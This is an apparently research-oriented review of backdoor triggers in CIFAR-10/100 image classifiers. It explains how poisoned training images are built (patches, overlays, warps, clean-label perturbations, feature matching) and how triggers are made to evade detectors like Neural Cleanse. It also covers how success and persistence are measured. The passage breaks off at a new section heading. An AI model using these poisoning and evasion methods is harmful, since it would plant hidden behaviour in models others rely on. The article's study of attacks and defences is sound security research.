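# Backdoor triggers in CIFAR image classifiers: how they are planted and how long they last

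## What a backdoor in a CIFAR classifier is and how it is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoored classifier does this normally unless a picture contains a trigger, which is a change to the image, or a feature in it, that makes the network output a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class. The attacker usually plants the backdoor by altering a small part of the training data. Because the model labels ordinary test pictures correctly, whoever deploys it has little reason to suspect anything. Researchers run experiments to measure how much planting the backdoor lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and how much of the backdoor remains after further training. They have run a large share of these experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small photographs.

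### The datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from a larger collection, 80 million tiny images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or 5,000 and 1,000 per class. CIFAR-100 has the same totals but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images and 100 test images. Many of its classes are similar (hamster, mouse, rabbit, shrew and squirrel form one group), and it is much harder to classify. In *BackdoorBench*, a shared code base for testing attacks and defences, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on both datasets without any poisoned images. It labelled 93.65% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10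 and 70.97% on CIFAR-100.

Researchers study backdoors on CIFAR mostly because networks train much faster on its 32-pixel images than on large photographs. One group can therefore train thousands of networks and vary one thing at a time. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets to compare trigger sizes, positions, colours and poison rates, with five repetitions of each setting. Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence.

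Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in another work with the short title *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even simpler set of handwritten digits. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR results are therefore plentiful and fairly easy to compare with one another, but this doesn't show whether they hold on other datasets.

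### One poisoned image, from alteration to test

Suppose an attacker takes a training photograph of a truck, paints a bright three-by-three block of pixels in one corner, and changes the label from "truck" to "deer". This alters nine of the image's 1,024 pixels. The attacker does the same to 499 other images, of things such as trucks, ships and birds, and returns all 500 to the training set of 50,000.

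Training then runs as usual. The network passes over the whole set many times and, after each small batch, adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss $\ell$, a penalty that grows as the network's predictions depart from the given labels. With $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger and $t$ for the target class, the weights that come out are roughly those that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{clean } (x,y)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned } x} \ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, t\big).$$

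Training does not distinguish between the clean and poisoned images. The poisoned images have almost nothing in common except the block, so a rule that links the block to "deer" fits all 500 of them. The rule barely affects how the network classifies the clean images, because none of them contain the block. At test time, the network classifies a new photograph of a ship as "deer" if the attacker has added the block, and as "ship" otherwise.

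The poison rate is the number of altered images divided by the size of the whole training set. In the 2025 review by Abad and colleagues, the most common rates were 1% and 5%, which on either CIFAR set means 500 and 2,500 images. Some authors divide by the size of one class instead, which makes the rate for the same attack ten times higher on CIFAR-10 and a hundred times higher on CIFAR-100. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), for example, poisoning 6% of one CIFAR-10 class means altering 300 images, or 0.6% of the training set.

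| Images altered | Share of the training set | Share of one CIFAR-10 class | Share of one CIFAR-100 class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 30% | more than the class holds |
| 5,000 | 10% | 100% | more than the class holds |

The last two columns matter for attacks that leave every label correct. Such an attacker normally poisons only images that already belong to the target class, which limits the poison rate to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

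### What the attacker controls

In the truck example, the attacker can change both images and labels. This is the classic setting, and most patterned triggers are planted this way. The attacker picks a pattern, such as a patch, faint overlay, wave or warp, and pairs it with a false label.

A backdoor is harder to plant when the attacker cannot change the labels. If an image of a deer has a bright block in the corner and is correctly labelled "deer", the network can learn to predict the label from the deer, with little need for the block. Clean-label attacks must overcome this, and many use feature-based triggers, which build on features that a network already associates with a class. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a fixed pattern. The attacker adds it to a few target-class images and does not control the labels, the network or the training procedure.

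An attacker may also control the labels but not the images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, name two ordinary ways this can happen: paid crowd workers supply the labels, or another model does. Their attacker flips 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, 3% of the set, and leaves every image unchanged. No image in the training set contains the trigger, which appears only at test time. Although this attacker changes only labels, it chooses which ones to flip by first training models on a copy of the images with the trigger added. Yang and colleagues' attacker trains no models. It is therefore hard to call either attacker weaker, and attackers can be clearly ranked by control only at the extremes.

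A stronger attacker runs the whole training process and can adjust the trigger and the network's weights together. Wu and colleagues sort 20 attacks by the access they need. Twelve need only the data, seven need control of training, and one falls under both headings. They place WaNet, which warps an image slightly, among the attacks that control training, and its original recipe does mix in extra warped images with correct labels during training. But in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) run WaNet with an attacker who can change only the data, so two results for "WaNet" may concern rather different attacks. Outside these categories, some attackers edit the weights of a finished model, as Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*.

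### Clean accuracy, attack success and the floor

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier $f$. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that it labels correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y],$$

where $D$ is the test set and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The cost of an attack is the gap between this figure and the clean accuracy of a model with the same training but no poison. Small gaps mean little. Yang and colleagues' poisoned CIFAR-10 model scored 94.55% and their clean one 94.14%, and nobody should conclude that poison improves a classifier.

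The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{|D_{y \neq t}|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D,\; y \neq t} \mathbf{1}[f(T(x)) = t].$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images of the target class, because a deer classified as "deer" is no evidence of a backdoor. If the target class were included, 1,000 of the 10,000 triggered images would be deer, and a model with no backdoor that recognises 94% of them would score at least 9.4%. A true success rate of 50% would be measured as about 55%. On CIFAR-100, the distortion is at most one percentage point.

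Abbasi and colleagues do not apply this condition and define the rate over the whole test distribution. Dey and Islam count only the 1,000 test images of a single source class, the class whose images the attacker wants misclassified, because their attack targets one pair of classes at a time. Yang and colleagues use all non-target images for most attacks, but only source-class images for an attack designed around one source class. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting percentages are not directly comparable.

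Even when the right images are counted, the success rate is not zero for a network trained without poisoned images, because it still mistakes some dogs for cats, with or without a trigger. Dey and Islam train on clean labels to measure this background rate for each pair of classes, and find about 6% for dogs read as cats and 0.1% for trucks read as deer. A perfect repair should be expected to bring the success rate down to the background rate for that pair. A success rate of 6% is therefore about normal for dogs read as cats, but far above the background rate for trucks read as deer.

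The floor depends on the trigger as well as on the classes. Yang and colleagues' checkerboard pattern sent 5.20% of non-target images to the target class in a clean CIFAR-10 model. In *Enhancing Clean Label Backdoor Attack with Two-phase Specific Triggers* (2022), triggers optimised by the attacker reached up to 45.65% on a model with no backdoor. With a trigger like that, later training could erase everything the poison had added and still leave a success rate above 40%. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) already included a check for this, listing how a cleanly trained network classifies the triggered images, alongside the results for repaired models.

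Wu and colleagues add a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. It detects incomplete repairs. For example, a model may stop classifying triggered trucks as "deer" and start classifying them as "frog". The attack success rate then falls to zero, although the trigger still causes misclassification.

### Kinds of later training

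Persistence is how much of the attack success rate remains after a stated amount of further training, which can mean several different procedures. The simplest is fine-tuning, which continues training on clean images. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) represents the network as $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ stands for all the layers that turn an image into a list of features and $w$ for the last layer, which turns features into a class. Fine-tuning can update the whole network or only $w$.

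A backdoor can look permanent if only the last layer is fine-tuned, even when fine-tuning all layers would weaken it. One CIFAR-10 model was backdoored at a 1% poison rate by an attack that adds a different faint pattern to each image. Its attack success rate was 79.54% before fine-tuning, 82.39% after fine-tuning the last layer, and 30.16% after fine-tuning all layers. Fine-tuning all layers also lowered clean accuracy from 94.83% to 92.59%.

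Owners also retrain models for reasons that have nothing to do with backdoors, such as a change in the pictures the model receives. Li and colleagues imitate this by training on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then updating the model 15 times on images from the other half, with the hue shifted a little further each time. A model without updates drops from 92% to 74% accuracy over those rounds, so the updates do real work, and whatever happens to the backdoor is a side effect. (Their default poison rate of 10% applies to the first half, which makes it 2,500 images and not 5,000.)

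*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) studies backdoors in models that learn new tasks or classes one after another, often without access to the old images. Networks trained this way tend to forget old classes. If the model forgets the target class, the attack success rate will fall for a reason that has little to do with the trigger, so papers should report clean accuracy on the old classes alongside it.

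Distillation differs from all of these because it starts a new network. This "student" is trained to reproduce the answers of the finished "teacher" and inherits none of its weights. If the images are clean, the trigger never appears in the student's training data, so a backdoor can reach the student only through the teacher's answers. This is plausible because a label-only attack also relies only on the labels of clean images, and Dey and Islam list distillation among the ways an outsider could gain control of training labels.

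Whether a backdoor counts as persistent depends on how persistence is defined. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has an attack success rate of 99%, and the clean-model floor for its trigger is 2%. The owner updates the model five times on clean data, and the rate falls to 88%, 70%, 47%, 41% and finally 40%. Li and colleagues count how many updates a backdoor stays above a threshold, which they set at 50%, so by their measure this one lasts two updates. Someone who compares the final model with the floor would call it persistent, because 3,600 of 9,000 triggered images still go to the target class and ordinary mistakes would account for only 180.

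If the owner trains the model for longer, until the attack success rate falls to 2%, both observers would agree that it is clean. Suppose a third observer then retrains it on ten poisoned images and the rate returns to 95%, while a model that never had a backdoor needs 200 such images to reach that rate. The third observer would conclude that part of the backdoor was still in the weights.

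## Demonstrations that add a pattern to images and change their labels

The simplest patterned trigger is a bright block that makes a network classify trucks as deer. Since 2017, researchers have also used faint overlays, patterns computed separately for each image, and slight distortions of the whole image, usually to make the trigger harder for people or detection software to find.

### The formula for patches and overlays

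One formula covers both a solid patch and a faint overlay:

$$T(x) = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m \odot p.$$

Here $x$ is the original image and $p$ is the pattern, stored as an image of the same size. The mask $m$ is 1 where the pattern goes and 0 elsewhere, the opacity $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A patch covers a small area at full opacity, while a blended overlay covers the whole image at low opacity.

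Take four neighbouring pixels in one colour channel, where 0 is dark and 255 is bright:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 64 | 200 | 30 |
| After a white patch on pixels 3 and 4 | 120 | 64 | 255 | 255 |
| Pattern for an overlay | 250 | 10 | 100 | 230 |
| After the overlay at opacity 0.2 | 146 | 53 | 180 | 70 |

Overlaying a pattern value of 250 on an image value of 120 at 20% opacity gives 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 250 = 146. At this opacity, no value can change by more than 51, a fifth of the full range, but nearly all of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image change a little. A three-by-three patch changes at most 27 values but completely replaces the original pixels.

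### BadNets and the blended attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays another firm to train a network and then checks its accuracy on images the firm has never seen. Gu and colleagues began with the handwritten digits of MNIST and brightened either one pixel or a small group of pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. With the single pixel, they tried to make the network mistake each digit for each of the other nine, 90 combinations in all. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a normal network's, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of digits.

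They then added images of stickers to photographs of American traffic signs. Depending on the sticker, the networks classified 90.3% to 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a normal network. To test the trigger on a real sign, they stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

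In this scenario the attacker runs the training and may even set the network's weights by hand, but Gu and colleagues needed little of that control. They added copies of random training images, stamped with the pattern and given false labels, and trained as usual, though in some runs they had to adjust the step size or batch size. Later papers therefore usually treat their attack, BadNets, as one that changes only the training data.

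In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training images and can only add a few examples. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The overlay was either a cartoon of Hello Kitty or an image of random noise. They also tried pictures of glasses. Blending the glasses faintly onto a face is the formula above with a glasses-shaped mask.

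With the noise pattern at opacity 0.2, adding 115 images to the training set was enough to plant a backdoor. Accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without poison. The attack succeeded on 53.74% of faces when the test images had the same opacity, and on 97.43% when Chen and colleagues raised the test opacity to 0.5. They counted a prediction only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85. An attacker can keep the pattern faint in the training set, where somebody may look at the images, and make it stronger at test time.

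### Triggers that differ from image to image

Defenders can search for a trigger that uses the same pattern in every image. Neural Cleanse, a widely used detection method, finds the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to a given class, and flags the classifier if one class needs an unusually small pattern. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, tried to defeat such searches by giving each image its own trigger. A second network, the generator $g$, produces a pattern for each image, which the attacker inserts with a mask as before.

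Left to itself, the generator would settle on one pattern for all images. Nguyen and Tran prevent this with a penalty on pairs of images,

$$\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert},$$

which grows when two different images get nearly the same pattern. They also teach the classifier to ignore mismatched triggers. During training, an image has a 10% chance of getting its own trigger and the target label, and a 10% chance of getting a trigger made for another image while keeping its correct label. Otherwise it stays as it is.

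Removing the mismatched examples lets a trigger made for one image work on others, and Neural Cleanse then detects the backdoor. Removing only the penalty makes the generator produce the same pattern for every image. The classifier must then give both the true class and the target class for the same kind of input, and its accuracy stays at 10%, no better than guessing. Removing both produces a classifier that behaves like an ordinary BadNets model.

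An attacker using Input-Aware must train the trigger generator and the classifier together, for about 600 passes through the data in the original work, and keep the generator to make triggers for new images. Abbasi and colleagues therefore list it both among attacks on the training data and among attacks that inject a trigger at test time.

A year later, *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) introduced an attack of the same name that bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, so the formula does not cover it. The attacker draws random displacements on a four-by-four grid and smoothly enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Each pixel of the new image then takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the old one. If the first pixel in the table above takes its value from a point 0.3 pixels to the right, its new value is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 64, or about 103. If both pixels had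 been 120, the value would have stayed at 120.

WaNet's attacker applies the same fixed warp to every image. The warp alters edges and leaves flat areas unchanged, so the changed pixel values differ between images. Some authors call the trigger specific to each image, but this is true only of the pixel values. The warp is hard to see. Forty people who had been told how the attack worked mistook 38.6% of warped traffic signs for genuine ones, where guessing would give 50%. The highest figure for four older triggers was 8.7%.

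WaNet warps 10% of the images and gives them the target label. Another 20% get the warp plus a random distortion and keep their correct labels, which teaches the network to react only to the exact warp. Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker fully controls training, but the method changes only the data, so an attacker who supplies a dataset could prepare it in advance. To do the same with Input-Aware, that attacker would first have to train a generator against their own classifier.

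Recent work often runs both attacks without changing the victim's training procedure. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) allows the attacker to change only the data. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the training procedure unchanged.

### Why networks learn these triggers easily

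In the truck example, one rule linking the block to "deer" fits every stamped image. No feature of real deer predicts the label as reliably. Horses and dogs also have brown fur, many deer have no antlers, and at 32 pixels some deer are little more than a shape against grass. The object in a stamped image almost never matches the "deer" label, so without the rule the network would have to memorise hundreds of exceptions.

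The weight updates also reinforce the block, because each stamped image pushes the weights in a similar direction. Zhu and colleagues approximate the total push from $N$ stamped images as $N$ times a single vector. Pushes from ordinary images partly cancel. For example, a brown deer strengthens the link between brown fur and "deer", while a brown horse weakens it.

A faint overlay can be just as easy to detect because it changes so many values. Suppose a pattern sets each of the 3,072 colour values to black or white at random and is blended in at an opacity of 0.04. Blending adds about 10 to the values where the pattern is white and nothing to the rest. If a detector sums the values where the pattern is white and subtracts those where it is black, the pattern adds about 15,700 to the result in every triggered image. The photograph itself contributes about 3,300 in either direction if its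 values typically lie 60 above or below their average. A convolutional network does not compute exactly this sum, but the example shows how a change of 10 per value can be detectable in a picture that varies much more.

Nguyen and Tran's results support this account, although they ran the test for another reason. They tested two Input-Aware models on blurred CIFAR-10 images. In the first model, the attack is meant to assign every triggered image to a single target class. In the second, it is meant to assign each triggered image to the class listed after its true one, so the network has to recognise the object to produce the attacker's label.

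| Blur | Single target: clean accuracy | Single target: attack success | Next class: clean accuracy | Next class: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.65% | 99.32% | 94.49% | 93.16% |
| 3 × 3 pixels | 69.30% | 99.61% | 68.37% | 66.63% |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 35.24% | 99.67% | 34.76% | 35.29% |

With a single target class, the trigger works even when the network can hardly recognise anything else. When the target label also depends on the object, attack success falls by almost as many percentage points as clean accuracy. The experiment has no control for blurred images that might have been assigned to the single target class without a trigger, but the difference between the models is hard to explain otherwise.

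The network may learn a different trigger from the one the attacker intended, and a high attack success rate alone does not reveal this. When Nguyen and Tran trained WaNet without the extra distorted images, clean accuracy and attack success were about as high as with them. But a test with Neural Cleanse showed that a few scattered pixels were enough to activate the backdoor. The network had learned small artefacts of the warping process instead of the warp itself.

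In the first layer of their digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found filters that responded specifically to the trigger. The traffic sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the stickers appeared at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues plotted the last convolutional layer of one of these networks and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the sticker was present.

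### How early the network learns the trigger

If the trigger is easier to learn than the objects, the network should fit the poisoned images first. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) bases a defence on this. A classifier's loss on an image is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label. In a ten-class network, the loss starts at around 2.3 and reaches 0.5 when the label's probability is about 61%. According to the paper, poisoned images from most attacks easily get below 0.5. Early in training, the defence raises the loss on an image whenever it falls below a threshold. It then sets aside the small share of images with the lowest losses as suspected poison and trains the network to unlearn them.

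Zhu and colleagues later tested this defence alongside their own. On CIFAR-10, it cut attack success from 99.93% to 3.04% for BadNets and from 98.63% to 16.23% for the blended attack. On CIFAR-100, it cut the success of BadNets, the blended attack and WaNet to below 2%, but barely reduced that of two other attacks. SIG, which adds a wave to correctly labelled images, still succeeded 97.61% of the time. DUBA, which hides a trigger in an image's pixels and frequencies and gives the image a false label, succeeded 95.20% of the time. For these two attacks, either the early losses did not identify the poisoned images or the unlearning step failed.

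Low early loss is also an unreliable sign of poison. When Zhu and colleagues applied the same defence to unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images, clean accuracy was 70.35%, compared with 91.19% under normal training. The defence always sets aside the images with the lowest losses, which in an unpoisoned set are just the easy ones.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Zhu and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They added a short two-layer branch to a 16-layer network, averaged the predictions of the two paths, and trained them together on poisoned CIFAR-10 images for five epochs (passes through the data). Under all five attacks they tried, the short branch had higher attack success and lower accuracy on clean images than the main one. The ratio between the sizes of the error signals in the two branches was about 1 before training. It rose above 20 for BadNets images within the first few epochs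 and stayed near 1 for clean images.

This supports the view that a simple part of the network can learn a trigger before the rest does. However, the short branch contained an attention layer designed to focus on recurring patterns, which helped it learn the trigger first. Under ordinary training, the main branch eventually learns the trigger too.

Zhu and colleagues' defence relies on a network fitting poisoned images early in training. They tested it against an attack meant to slow that fitting, which adjusted each trigger to keep a network's predictions as uncertain as possible. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 99.99% to 0%. They concluded that triggers tuned against one network lose much of their effect on another that starts from different random weights.

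### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The table below gives attack success rates for models without any defence, all at a 10% poison rate. The column for the original work shows the rates the inventors reported in 2020 and 2021. BadNets and the blended attack have no original CIFAR figures because their inventors used other images.

| Attack | Original, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | Pretrained, CIFAR-10 | From scratch, CIFAR-100 | Pretrained, CIFAR-100 |
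|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | – | 99.93% | 97.30% / 98.23% | 100.00% | 94.79% / 95.41% |
| Blended | – | 98.63% | 83.98% / 87.08% | 99.52% | 81.17% / 90.74% |
| Input-Aware | 99.32% | 85.03% | 88.32% / 91.11% | not tested | 85.56% / 91.58% |
| WaNet | 99.55% | 92.27% | 60.29% / 63.80% | 94.29% | 53.91% / 55.14% |

Zhu and colleagues produced the "from scratch" results by training networks with random starting weights for 200 epochs. Abad and colleagues produced the "pretrained" results by taking networks already trained on ImageNet and training them on CIFAR for at most 20 epochs. The first figure in each pair is for ResNet-18 and the second is for VGG-19, two standard network designs.

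Poisoning lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the unpoisoned network of Zhu and colleagues scored 91.19%, and the poisoned ones scored 90.46% for BadNets, 90.30% for the blended attack and 89.71% for WaNet. Part of that loss may come from having fewer correctly labelled training images rather than from the trigger. On CIFAR-100, their three poisoned networks scored between 73.14% and 75.93%, but the loss can't be calculated without an unpoisoned baseline.

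Abad and colleagues report baselines for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but they give only one clean accuracy figure for each poisoned network design, rather than one for each attack. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from a baseline of 79.04% to 78.90% for ResNet-18 and from 88.14% to 87.80% for VGG-19. The drops were larger on CIFAR-100, from 52.40% to 51.64% for ResNet-18 and from 63.89% to 62.21% for VGG-19.

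The reported attack success rates on CIFAR-10 may be slightly too high because the test may have included images from the target class. Clean models reportedly classified about 10% of triggered images as the target class, roughly the rate expected if those images were included. A correction of a few points would not change the overall conclusion.

The WaNet row shows that one demonstration is weak evidence of how well an attack works in general. Nguyen and Tran trained eight models with eight different random warps, and attack success varied by only about 0.2 points around 99.4%. With the pretrained ResNet-18, it is 39 points lower than with their recipe. The network design is probably not the main reason, since VGG-19 gives nearly the same result as ResNet-18. The remaining differences include the starting weights, the length of training and how each group prepared the poisoned images, and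 the figures don't separate their effects. The weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10 also changes, from Input-Aware when training starts from scratch to WaNet with pretrained networks.

A successful demonstration shows that at least one network, under one training setup, can learn the trigger with little loss of clean accuracy. The evidence for BadNets is broader because its success rate stays above 94% in every column. The researchers tested the models before any further training, so these rates don't measure persistence, and a backdoor that starts at 99% may fade sooner than one that starts at 85%.

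The settings also favour the attacker. A 2023 comparison of triggers by Abad and colleagues lists earlier attack papers with poison rates from 0.5% to 50%. At the 10% used here, an attacker who picks CIFAR-100 images at random adds about 4,950 false examples to a target class with 500 real ones. Even a 1% poison rate would almost double the target class. Chen and colleagues argued that counting labels would not expose their attack, because some people in their face dataset already had far more images than others. All CIFAR-100 classes are the same size, so counting labels would expose this attack. Anyone who opens the poisoned files can also see that the labels are wrong, such as a truck labelled "deer", however well the trigger is hidden.

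## Demonstrations that keep labels correct and rely on image features

False labels can expose poisoned images. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by how poorly each image fitted its label. Of the 50,000 images in the set, 100 had a trigger and a false label, and about 20 of these were among the 300 that ranked worst. Clean-label attacks avoid this kind of detection by leaving every label correct.

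Simply stamping a trigger on correctly labeled images hardly works. Turner and colleagues stamped a corner pattern on 1,250 images of the target class, a quarter of the class, and attack success passed 50% for only one of the ten target classes. With false labels, 75 images were enough. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) found in *Narcissus* that the simple method requires poisoning a very large share of the target class, such as 70% on CIFAR-10.

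The difference arises because, with the usual loss, an image pushes up the network's score for its label in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. For a clear photograph of a deer, $p$ might be 0.99, which makes the push 0.01. For a truck labelled "deer", $p$ might be 0.001, which makes the push 0.999, about a hundred times as large. A stamp on a correctly labelled deer therefore has little effect on the weights.

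### Making the object harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues' answer is to lower $p$. Before adding the trigger, they alter each target-class image so that a network has trouble recognising the object, although a person still sees it. Their more effective method uses adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to mislead a network:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big).$$

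Here $y$ is the correct label, $\varepsilon$ limits the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, and $f_\theta$ is a surrogate model, which the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's network. The attack used an $\varepsilon$ of 300. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR image, that is a change of about 5.4 per value on the scale from 0 to 255.

Their other method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers into an image. They find the list that best reproduces a frog and the list that best reproduces a horse, then generate an image from the list a fifth of the way from the first to the second. The image still looks like a frog but is blurrier.

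With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisoned images gave more than 50% attack success for half of the target classes. Clean accuracy stayed at 87%, or 92% with data augmentation (random flips and small shifts), except when all 5,000 images of a class were poisoned. The network then relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified every clean image of that class.

Data augmentation made the single corner pattern almost useless, because a flip moves it and a crop can cut it off. Turner and colleagues therefore put the pattern in all four corners, and augmentation then increased attack success. They also made the pattern much fainter in the training images. For every class where the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, using the full-strength pattern at test time raised the success rate to nearly 100%.

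Turner and colleagues checked their explanation by following the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as for clean images or lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was classifying them by the trigger. The object still has to be partly recognisable. A little random noise in place of the computed perturbation strengthened the attack, but a lot of noise weakened it. Turner and colleagues suggest that a network trained on images without clear features learns only a weak link between trigger and class, which fails when the trigger appears on a clear picture of something else. The same reasoning may explain why the blurry GAN images worked less well. The GAN version can still succeed with enough poisoned images. In *HaS-Nets* (2020), it reached 93% attack success on CIFAR-10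 with 25% of the target class poisoned, before the defence under test reduced this to 12%.

### Adding a regular signal

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, leave the object as it is and add a weak signal that is the same in every poisoned image. For colour photographs they use a horizontal sine wave,

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right),$$

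where $i$ is the row, $j$ the column, $m$ the width of the image, $f$ the number of waves across it and $\Delta$ their height. With $f=6$ and $\Delta=20$, a 32-pixel image gets six faint vertical bands that change its values by at most 20. Later work calls the attack SIG. It is the wave attack that Anti-Backdoor Learning barely reduced on CIFAR-100, and other experiments combine similar waves with false labels.

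The choice of signal depends on the images. On handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a slow ramp from dark to bright, which a network can easily detect against a plain background. The ramp failed on traffic signs, which have much more texture, so they switched to the wave. After they poisoned 20% of the target class, networks classified 26% to 73% of triggered signs as the target at the weakest test strength they report and 78% to 93% at the strongest, depending on the class. These averages cover only the seven sign classes easiest to attack, so the rate over all signs must be lower. Clean accuracy stayed above 95% for every class.

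Barni and colleagues did not test their wave trigger on CIFAR, but Yang and colleagues later did. The attack succeeded 92.5% of the time with 500 poisoned images, or 10% of a CIFAR-10 class. Its success rate was 0.36% when they poisoned only 20 images and changed no pixel value by more than 10.

Barni and colleagues say that the network should treat the backdoor signal as sufficient for the target class but not necessary. The network does not learn the signal if too few images contain it, and it stops learning what the class looks like if too many do. This second problem occurred when Turner and colleagues poisoned an entire class.

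### Matching triggered images in feature space

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, keep the trigger out of the training images altogether. They assume that the victim takes a network already trained on other images and adapts it to a new task. The attacker also has this network and can compute the features $\phi$ that it extracts from any image. Let $\tilde{s}$ be an image of the source class with the trigger pasted on, and $t$ a clean image of the target class. The poisoned image $z$ solves

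$$\min_z \;\lVert \phi(z) - \phi(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert z - t\rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

A person sees $z$ as the target-class image, because no colour value differs by more than 16. But the features that $\phi$ computes from $z$ resemble those of a source-class image with the trigger. If the victim trains only the layers above $\phi$, those layers learn to give the target label to the features of triggered images, although no training image contains the trigger.

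On pairs of ImageNet classes, the hidden trigger did about as well as BadNets, which shows the trigger openly and uses false labels. With 400 poisoned images, the adapted networks still classified 21.4% of triggered source images correctly under the hidden attack and 22.3% under BadNets. The results are similar because, when the lower layers are frozen, the last layer receives nearly the same input in both cases.

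On CIFAR-10, Saha and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two classes, such as birds and dogs, and averaged the results over ten pairs. The trigger was an 8-by-8 patch in one corner, covering a sixteenth of the image. Clean accuracy fell from 100% to 97.1%, and accuracy on triggered source images fell from 99.3% to 18.2%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image is assigned to the target class, so attack success rose from 0.7% to about 82%. But they added 800 poisoned images to about 3,000 clean ones, so roughly a fifth of the training set was poisoned. A two-class network is also easier to push to the wrong class than a ten-class one. In a 20-class ImageNet test where the trigger had to work on images from every other class, attack success was 30.7%.

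Saha and colleagues expected a weaker attack if the victim trained more layers, because the features they had matched would then change. They tested this on ImageNet pairs, using features from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older network design:

| Layers trained by the victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered source images | Implied attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 98.4% | 50.4% | 49.6% |
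| All three fully connected layers | 98.3% | 64.6% | 35.4% |

The attack weakened by 14 percentage points, less than the standard deviation of 16 to 18 points across class pairs. The experiment also doesn't test the situation behind their prediction, because the matched features came from a convolutional layer below all the layers being trained and so stayed the same in both runs. The runs differed in how much freedom the layers above had to separate poisoned images from triggered ones. If a victim trained the whole network, the matched features would change too, and the attack might weaken much more.

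The result also does not measure persistence, because the poisoned images were in the training data both times and the trained layers started from random weights.

### Building the trigger from features of the target class

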